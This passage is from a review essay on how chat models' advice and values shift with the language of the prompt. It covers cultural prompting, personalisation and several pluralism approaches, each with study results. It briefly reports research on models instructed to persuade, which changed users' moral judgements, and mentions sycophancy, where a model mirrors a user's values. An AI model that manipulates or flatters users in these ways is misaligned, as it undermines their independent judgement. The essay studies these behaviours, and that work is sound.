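The Indians saved 99 seconds per text (35%) and the Americans 71 seconds (30%), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the Americans benefited more, because their writing speed divided by the number of suggestions they accepted was higher. This measure uses total writing speed rather than the gain in speed, and people who accept fewer suggestions will tend to score higher on it, so it is poor evidence that the suggestions helped Americans more.

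There is better evidence that the Indians' and Americans' writing became more alike. Agarwal and colleagues converted each text into numbers representing its meaning and style, then measured how similar the texts were on a scale from −1 to 1. The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them (d = 0.44). Texts also became more similar within each country, so part of the increase reflects writing becoming more uniform overall.

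The researchers compared writers who had suggestions with writers from the other country who did not. The suggestions brought Indians closer to the Americans' natural style (d = 0.22) than they brought Americans to the Indians' (d = 0.12), but both effects are small. The significance tests overstate the certainty of these results because they treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although the same 118 people wrote them all.

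A simple classifier correctly identified each writer's country from the text 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, not far above the 50% or so expected from random guessing. The emails contained no festivals or dishes that could reveal the writer's country, so the suggestions must have changed something subtler. Grammar correction does not seem to explain the drop, because the suggestions reduced errors about equally in both groups.

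Some changes are visible to a reader. Indians who wrote about the festival of Diwali without suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Lakshmi, while those with suggestions wrote more about family gatherings and gifts. With suggestions, descriptions of biryani called it "rich" and "aromatic" and lost regional details. There is much less evidence that the suggestions changed people's choice of topic. Three of the 24 Indians without suggestions picked Christmas, compared with five of the 36 with them, which is nearly the same share.

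Since everyone wrote in English, the experiment measures the effect of a default in one language. In a newer experiment, *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026), 86 Japanese and 89 American employees wrote emails in their own language to an imaginary boss to ask a favour, disagree or refuse a task. Each wrote one email alone, one from a direct AI draft and one from an indirect, apologetic AI draft. The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness, such as apologies, per 100 words.

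| Draft | Change in Japanese emails | Change in American emails |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −3.70 | −0.53 |
| Indirect | +0.23 | +4.90 |

Without a draft, the Japanese emails had more of these markers, as expected. When given a draft, both groups moved towards its style, and they moved furthest when it differed most from their own. Sakai and colleagues take this to mean that mismatched drafts have more influence. A simpler explanation is that 87% to 95% of the words in the final emails came from the drafts. If people submit a draft almost unchanged, their style will shift most when the draft is least like their own writing.

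The drafts in the experiment were also unusually far apart, because the researchers selected the pairs with the greatest contrast. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all wrote considerably less direct drafts when the researchers prompted them in Japanese rather than English. A Japanese employee who asks for a draft in Japanese is therefore less likely to get the American style than the experiment might suggest. A default that changes with the language may help users in this case.

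### Effects on opinions and priorities

People can keep a model's wording without adopting its values. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether a conversation changes what people consider important. Two hundred American adults read three real dilemmas, including one about a better-paid job in a city where the person's partner did not want to live. After each, they wrote advice and filled in part of a standard values questionnaire.

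Before giving advice on the second dilemma, 150 of the participants discussed it with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. The models had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The main score was the importance of personal values, such as achievement and independence, minus the importance of social values, such as tradition and care for others.

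After the chat, this score rose 0.31 to 0.43 points more on the questionnaire's six-point scale than it did in the group that only read (d = 0.37 to 0.51). The increase was similar for all three models and came mainly from values such as success and status. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a model, the difference had almost disappeared.

This resembles a move towards individualism, but it is not clear that the models passed on their own values. The chats took almost four minutes longer than the reading, and thinking about a dilemma for longer might have a similar effect. A chat with a model that leaned towards social values would be a useful comparison. Rahman and colleagues also did not score which side people's advice took, so it is unclear whether the shift changed what people recommended.

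Longer-lasting effects have come from models instructed to persuade. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which five-minute chats with such a model changed people's moral judgements for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. But even open persuasion often fails. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), a study of 1,523 people, participants ended up on the side the model argued for in 53.7% of the conversations where it took one.

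*The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found that a model was equally persuasive whether the researchers described it as American or Chinese. But *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied less on a model's writing suggestions after seeing an overview of its answers to survey questions on subjects such as religion and trust. Ordinary users don't see such an overview in any language.

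None of these experiments compared the same conversation in two languages. They make it plausible that a model's leaning can affect users, but do not show that Hindi speakers and English speakers end up with different opinions because the model answers them differently.

### What people want from a model

The best evidence, from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), suggests that people do not prefer answers close to their own country's average. The researchers surveyed 3,000 people in each of five countries (Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States). Participants saw 20 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose the best of four replies to each. They read everything in their country's main language, except in India, where half read Hindi and half English, according to preference.

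For most requests, two of the four replies leaned towards opposite ends of a value scale, a third was balanced, and the fourth was Llama 3.3's default answer. The main analysis used two scales from research on the World Values Survey, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country but hardly at all between countries, so for these requests, knowing someone's nationality would help little in choosing a reply for them.

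Some of the variation within countries is probably noise. A person's score on each scale rests on only about seven choices, so someone who picked replies at random could easily look traditional or secular. Random choices would also make the countries look alike. Zhang and colleagues suggest that nationality may have mattered so little because most of the requests were uncontroversial. People from different countries might differ more over an arranged marriage than over productivity tips.

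The same team tested 21 models on these requests. In English, nearly all of them leaned towards secular and self-expression values, while people's preferences centred on the balanced replies. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values. Hindi also stood out in Jeripity Venkata's study of advice and Anthropic's study of conversations, although the three studies measured different things.

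Models' weaker Hindi may explain part of this. Zhang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to write an introduction to a paper about Wikipedia. In English it wrote an essay about inclusivity and civic engagement, while in Hindi it gave a plain list of benefits such as free access and saving time. The list could reflect different values, or it could just be a simpler answer from a small model.

Other research on preferences is less useful here. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links 1,500 people's ratings of model replies, deliberately including replies on controversial subjects, to detailed profiles of the raters. But all the participants spoke English, so the dataset cannot show whether people want different values in different languages. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) surveyed people in the United States, Australia, Germany and China in their own languages, but they chose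 between AI systems with different ethical features, not between pieces of advice.

### Three imagined users

The following people are invented. They illustrate what the findings could mean for individuals, and nobody has observed these exact cases.

Jeripity Venkata found much less individualist advice in Hindi than in English, so a bilingual user's choice of language could change the advice she gets. For example, a woman in Delhi who speaks both languages equally well might tell a model that her doctor has recommended therapy but her parents worry about gossip. In English, the model might encourage her to book an appointment, while in Hindi it might suggest first winning over an aunt whom her parents trust. She would never see this difference if she always asked in one language. Asking in both would give her two useful perspectives and might help her realise that neither is neutral.

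A Hindi speaker could write in English and mention that she is Indian, but she may not get the answer she would get in Hindi. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) distinguishes between these two ways of getting culturally specific advice. It put 600 real questions about work, friends, relationships and family to models in 13 languages, not including Hindi. For someone who speaks English and Chinese, the two answers would probably be more alike, as they were in Jeripity Venkata's study.

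Emre, who has lived in Germany for twenty years, asks a chat model in Turkish what to do about a manager who refuses to pay him for overtime. The model could assume that he lives in Turkey and refer him to a Turkish government office. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that models use the language of a question as a clue to the user's country and its institutions. The reply may sound sensible, and a migrant who does not know the German system well is least able to spot the mistake.

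It is harder to predict whether the model would also tell Emre to defer to his manager. Turkey has a high power distance score, but in Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's study, the models scored lower on it in Turkish than in any of the other ten languages. Emre may also have picked up German attitudes to work, or he may never have matched the Turkish average.

Meera, also from India, does not want the marriage her family is arranging. A model that matched the average Indian view perfectly might side with her relatives. The individualist default that many researchers criticise could be what she is looking for, and adding "I am from India" to her message might make the reply less supportive. Her Dutch neighbour Pieter wants to give up a good career to look after his father. A model that keeps advising him to put himself first reflects Dutch values better than his own.

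### Harm that nobody has measured

Anthropic states that it measured the values Claude expressed, not their effect on users. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* likewise leaves to future studies the questions of reliance, decision quality and harm. Even the advertising test that MIT Sloan describes recorded only which slogan a model recommended, not whether anyone bought the insurance.

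A study of harm would have to separate the effect of the model's default values from the effect of language on the reader, because bilingual people answer differently in their two languages. Researchers could recruit Hindi speakers who face a real decision and give them all advice in Hindi. Half would get the model's reply to a Hindi prompt, and half would get a careful translation of its reply to the same prompt in English. If the two groups made different decisions, or one group regretted its decisions more often a few months later, the cause would be the content of the advice, since everyone read it in the same language.

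## Fairness between languages and possible remedies

Default values that change with the prompt language could be unfair even if nobody has measured any harm from them. Whether they are unfair depends on what counts as a fair answer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the question of how a model should respond when people disagree from the question of whose judgements should define success. A developer could aim to give the same advice in every language, fit the advice to the values of the people who speak the language, fit it to the individual user, or set out several views.

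### The same advice or local advice

Suppose an employee thinks the plan her manager has just announced will fail. She asks a chat model in English whether to say so at tomorrow's meeting, and another employee asks the same question in Chinese.

The argument for giving both women the same advice is that they have the same problem, neither chose her first language, and someone who speaks both languages should not have to ask twice to find out what the model recommends. Farid and colleagues partly agree, since they treat inconsistency between languages as a fault in a model's moral reasoning. But they call a difference a problem when the model's framing does not match the norms people expect where they use it, which is closer to favouring advice that fits local norms. Li and colleagues note that bilingual people are not perfectly consistent in their own moral judgements.

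The main difficulty is deciding what the shared advice should be. A model that translated its English answer into every language would be consistent but would still favour the values of a few rich countries. A model could instead aim for the average of human opinion, which Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, suggest as the ideal for a model that cannot match every country at once. They found that DeepSeek-R1 matched opinion in the United States about as closely as the average did. It matched some other rich countries more closely than the average did, and most countries less closely, including Egypt, Libya and Myanmar. An average is also hard to turn into advice. If half of humanity would object at the meeting and half would keep quiet, the employee could not use the midpoint to decide what to do.

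For subjective questions, however, Liu and colleagues want answers that reflect the views of the people who speak the user's language. The best argument for this is that advice has to work where the user lives. If nobody at the second employee's company contradicts a manager in public, objecting at the meeting could damage her career without stopping the plan.

Part of the conflict disappears if the model advises both women to raise the problem, one at the meeting and the other in private. But if most people in the second woman's country would say nothing at all, a model that fits local values would have to advise her to keep quiet, and it would then no longer be giving everyone the same advice.

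One objection to local advice is that countries with quite different values share a language, as Yan Tao and colleagues point out in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. Another is that many people who write in English at work would rather express their own values than American ones.

A more serious objection is that matching a national average favours the majority's values, so a model that fits the country better would serve people disadvantaged by those values worse. In a country where most World Values Survey respondents agree that men make better business executives than women, a model that fitted the average perfectly might advise a woman to accept being passed over for promotion. It might also tell a gay employee to keep his partner secret, or a member of a religious minority not to ask for a religious holiday off.

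People are also divided about their own country's norms. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, wrote situations where a custom conflicts with a preference, such as a dinner in India where guests wait for the host while the food gets cold. They put some of these situations to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, asking what they would do and what would be socially appropriate. Participants agreed least about situations in their own country. Borah and colleagues suggest that this is because people see more variety within their own group. Participants may also have agreed more about other countries because they thought visitors should follow local customs.

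In Brazil and India, participants said they would follow their own preference more often than they considered appropriate. The difference was modest, but even with a well-run survey, a model meant to fit local values would have to choose between what people say they would do and what they think others expect.

### Whether the prompt language produces local advice

Current models often give advice that differs between languages but doesn't fit the local culture. Farid and colleagues conclude that the values a model expresses can depend on the language without reliably matching those of the people who speak it.

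Liu and colleagues report a better result. They had eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, answer 144 World Values Survey questions by giving a percentage for each option instead of picking one. They made 240 comparisons, covering ten countries and three kinds of prompt, and switching from English to the country's language improved the fit in over 82% of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average fit rose from 0.812 to 0.837 for China and from 0.841 to 0.861 for Germany. Naming the country in an English prompt had almost exactly the same effect.

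In the questionnaire studies, by contrast, naming a country worked much better than changing the language. Some of the difference may come from the percentage format and from the official translations, which the survey's respondents had also read. Liu and colleagues also chose only countries where the survey used a single language, so language indicated nationality as reliably as it can. The gains are small compared with the gaps between countries. DeepSeek-R1's fit, for example, was 0.897 with the United States and 0.786 with Egypt.

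### Fit with the individual user

The model could instead try to adapt to the individual user. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment by Stereotyping* that developers should judge personalisation by how well it preserves differences between individuals, not by how well it fits groups.

European data support them. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared the answers of ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4, with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. The prompts were all in English. Depending on the model, people's country explained 7% to 28% of the variation in how well its answers matched theirs. Adding 15 other facts, such as age, religion, education and income, raised this to 28% to 43%, which still left more than half of the variation unexplained. For most of the models, country mattered much less on 21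 questions about basic personal values than on the full set, which included political opinions.

Comparing countries can also miss unfairness within them. The next table shows some of the gaps Wightman and colleagues found, averaged over the ten models, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Better fit | Worse fit | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| People in Sweden | People in Bulgaria | 0.090 |
| Protestants | Muslims | 0.051 |
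| People most comfortable on their income | People struggling most on their income | 0.039 |
| Women | Men | 0.010 |

Wightman and colleagues suggest that the survey's questions on gender equality may explain the gap between women and men, because most models support equal rights. If so, moving a model towards the national average could make it fit women slightly less well.

A model needs information about individual users to adapt to them, and they may not want to give it. A model that repeats a user's own values back to her is also of little use as a second opinion. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, warns against this sycophancy. Borah and colleagues add that a model can "over-personalize" by treating a stated preference as enough and overlooking the customs around it. For example, an employee who likes to be blunt still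 needs to know how her manager is likely to react.

### Several views in one answer

A model can avoid guessing the user's values by describing the main options. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes "Overton pluralism", in which a model presents all reasonable perspectives on a subject. It distinguishes this from steerable pluralism, in which the model takes one perspective based on the context, as in cultural prompting and personalisation. In distributional pluralism, the model's replies roughly match the spread of opinion in a population. If 70% of people would keep quiet at the meeting, such a model would recommend silence in about 70% of its replies. This is useful in a simulated survey, but the advice given to one employee would depend on chance.

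*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) supports presenting a range of reasonable answers instead of a single conclusion. The employee would read the case for objecting at the meeting, for speaking to her manager privately and for saying nothing, with the likely consequences of each. She could then decide for herself, and the model would not need information about where she lives or what she believes.

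But someone has to decide which views are reasonable. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a system should not present or act on every preference people express. When it excludes a claim, it should say so and explain why. A list of options can also favor one of them. If the English list starts with the employee's right to speak and the Chinese list starts with her manager's authority, the two women may still get different advice.

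Models also have trouble identifying when a question needs several views. Borah and colleagues checked whether models' answers varied most in the situations that divided people most, and the highest correlation for any model was only 0.24. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) reports that on religion and corruption, models matched the direction of human consensus but appeared to exaggerate its strength. Such a model might present a disputed question as settled without mentioning the other side.

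### Differences in quality

None of these aims can justify a worse answer. If the Chinese reply gets employment law wrong or answers a different question, it does not show respect for Chinese culture. The very low accuracy that Farid and colleagues measured in Hindi may be a fault of this kind. The difference in caution that Anthropic found between Claude's English and Arabic conversations could be another, because Arabic speakers are less safe if they miss warnings that English speakers get.

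Researchers can tell the two kinds of difference apart by showing people who hold the local values what the reply left out. An employee who would never contradict her manager might still want to know that the manager's plan breaks a safety law. If she does, leaving it out is a fault in quality. By this test, a model should give the same facts, warnings and options in every language, even if it emphasises them differently.

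Farid and colleagues recommend asking models the same questions in translation, which can reveal unequal judgements. They also recommend using questions written by native speakers, which can then separate the effects of translation from real differences between communities.

### Naming the country

Cultural prompting is the easiest remedy, because anyone can add a sentence to a prompt. In 2024, Tao and colleagues published an influential test of it with five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and 107 countries and territories. They used ten survey questions that place a country on a map of survival versus self-expression values and traditional versus secular ones. The models answered first as an average person, then as an average person born and living in each country. The farther a model's position on the map was from a country's, the worse the model matched that country's values.

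Naming the country improved the fit for 71% to 81% of countries, depending on the model. These percentages count small and large improvements equally, so they don't show how much the fit improved. GPT-3's fit improved for 80% of countries, but its average distance fell only from 2.39 to 2.11. GPT-4o's fit improved for fewer countries (71%), but its average distance fell further, from 2.42 to 1.57.

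Naming the country reduced GPT-4o's distance from Jordan from 4.10 to 0.36, but increased its distance from Finland from 0.20 to 2.43 and from Switzerland from 0.45 to 2.48. When a model already fits a country, naming the country can improve the fit only slightly, and the model can overshoot by exaggerating what makes the country distinctive. Taiwan is a different kind of failure, since the model started far away, at 2.40, and ended up further away, at 3.94.

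Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the test on five newer downloadable models. They also tried software that writes the instruction automatically. A second model proposes wordings, and the software keeps those that bring the answers closest to the survey results for a set of training countries. The table shows average distances. The last column gives results for the most successful version of the software, only on countries it had not trained on.

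| Model | No country named | Country named | Optimised instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

Naming the country reduced the average distance for all five models, and the optimised instruction reduced it further for four, but the fit got worse for some countries. The optimised instruction may only have made the models less liberal. All five start near the self-expression end of the map, so this change alone would bring them closer to most countries without adding any knowledge about those countries.

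In the Princeton senior thesis *Prompt and Prejudice*, Rajesh (2026) tested eight models on eight countries. Naming the country often brought the answers closer to the survey results, but the effect varied greatly between models and between countries. A shorter distance and movement in the right direction did not always occur together. For example, if a country is one point to the right of a model and the model moves three points to the right, the direction is correct but the distance doubles. Names that hinted at the user's background also influenced the answers but worked less reliably than naming the country.

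Cultural prompting gives weaker results on Hofstede's questionnaire. When Luther and Brown named six countries in turn, the total distance from the human scores fell for seven of their eight models, but Llama 3.1 moved away from the named country in five of the six cases. Over all eight models, the distance fell for the United States, India, Japan and China but rose by 14% for France and 4% for Iran. In their study of English and Chinese prompts, naming the United States or China reduced the distance by 18.7% in English but only 4.9% in Chinese, which also suggests that cultural prompting works better in English.

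Naming a country can also bring out stereotypes. When Luther and Brown named Japan, the models rated free time as so unimportant that their indulgence scores fell below the human ones. Borah and colleagues found that models put custom before personal preference more often in Asian and Middle Eastern settings than in Western and Latin American ones. An employee who adds "I am from China" to her question might therefore get less support for speaking up, whatever she thinks about authority. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports a similar risk in another study, where models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimated those of people elsewhere.

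Giving models more detail about a person does not reliably help. Borah and colleagues told models the country, age and gender of the people whose choices the models were trying to match. The average error in predicting how often people followed their own preference fell from 0.188 to 0.146 for Qwen but rose from 0.092 to 0.128 for DeepSeek.

### Training on local data

A developer could change the default by training a model on local text, so that users would not have to name their country. Tao and colleagues mention a Swedish version of GPT and a government-backed Japanese project, but they note that few organisations can afford such work. Luther and Brown describe the results in both countries as limited. They add that a service with users from many cultures might need several models.

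The training studies on Arabic and Indian models also gave mixed results. Local training may still improve a model's grammar, knowledge of local law or understanding of slang, and these gains are worth having even if the model's values do not change.

If local training does change a model's values, it changes them for every user, including those who disagree with the majority. These users would need to be able to get a different view by asking for it, but Dierking and colleagues found that one-sided training can prevent this. A developer who trains a model on local values should therefore check that users can still steer it away from those values.

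### Learning from the user

A model can also use clues about the user from a profile or the conversation. Zhong and colleagues compared these two sources, using 55 questions and 1,000 respondents from the World Values Survey. The profiles listed facts such as age, education, occupation and continent. For the conversations, GPT-5 role-played each respondent asking for advice about a career or an investment.

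The table shows four of the seven models. Fit is the correlation between the model's answers and the person's. The last two columns show how often the model's answers were closer to the typical answers of the person's demographic group than the person's own answers were. For another randomly chosen member of the group, this figure would be about 50%.

| Model | Fit, no information | Fit, profile | Fit, conversation | Closer to group, profile | Closer to group, conversation |
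|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 81% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 80% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 83% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 55% | 44% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that profiles improve the average fit by replacing individuals with stereotypes. This is a fair description of what the user gets, but weak evidence that the models are at fault. Someone who knows only a stranger's age, education and job can hardly do better than guess the typical answers of similar people, so even an excellent guesser would score far above 50%.

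Zhong and colleagues also recommend that models learn about users from conversations, because the models' answers were then less like the group's. But answers can move away from the group without moving closer to the person. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 matched people slightly less well when given a conversation than when given no information. Conversations about careers and investments may reveal little about someone's views on religion or family, so conversations about personal problems might work better. In a test with 80 real conversations, answers again moved away from the group averages, but this does not show that they moved closer to the users' own values.

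Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Box Me In*, object to systems that give each user a fixed cultural label. Their own system updates its picture of the user with every message. It first picks several countries whose communication style seems compatible with what the user has written, and looks up their scores on Hofstede's six dimensions. It gives each country a weight according to how likely someone from there would be to write such a message, and averages the scores. Finally, it blends this average with an estimate based directly on the user's style:

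profile = (1 − λ) × weighted average of countries + λ × estimate from the user's style

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the direct estimate counts. Suppose the system gives equal weight to the United States, with an individualism score of 91, and India, with 48. The average is 69.5. If the direct estimate from the user's style is 80 and λ is 0.5, her individualism score becomes about 75. After her next message, the system might drop one of the countries and add another.

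Dai and colleagues tested the system on 450 simulated social tasks, such as negotiations, with GPT-4o as the grader. The overall score rose from 3.56 to 3.80 with Qwen2.5 7B and from 3.67 to 3.82 with Gemma 4 26B. These small gains are for the whole system, which also records what the other person seems to believe and want. The tests measured social skill and did not check whether real users got advice that fitted their values.

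The method also applies Hofstede's country scores to individuals, a use he rejected. The system would wrongly represent an Indian woman who insists on making her own decisions as partly American. That might be harmless if it only affected how direct the replies are. It would be more worrying if the system treated a few polite phrases as evidence that she wants to obey her manager.

### Anthropic's rules and asking the user

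Anthropic wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, to be wary of promoting its own views and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. This is partly because Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its views could make opinion more uniform. But the constitution also rules out deliberately vague answers given only to avoid controversy. Claude can therefore set out several options for the employee, but it should not use them to avoid giving its honest assessment if she asks for it.

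The constitution also suggests imagining 1,000 different people who might send the same message and choosing the best reply for all of them. For the question about the meeting, people writing in Chinese would probably work under different customs, on average, from people writing in English, so the best replies might differ somewhat. But both groups would include people who want to speak up and people who can't risk losing their jobs. A reply written for all 1,000 would have to serve these people too, not just fit the national average.

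Claude may fall short of these aims. Anthropic's study of conversations, published six months after the constitution, found that Claude's warmth and caution still varied with the language. The constitution also lets businesses that build on Claude stop users from changing the language of its replies. A business may have good reasons for this, but if some languages get better answers, its users cannot switch to them.

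The constitution tells Claude to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. The model could ask the employee what matters most to her: stopping the plan, staying on good terms with her manager or keeping her job safe. This question works in both English and Chinese, and she can answer it without describing her culture. Asking about her nationality would be of limited use because people within a country differ so much. She may not know what matters most to her yet, and she may get tired of answering a question every time she wants advice. The model could therefore give a short reply with the main options before asking. If the plan puts anyone in danger, the model should say so first.
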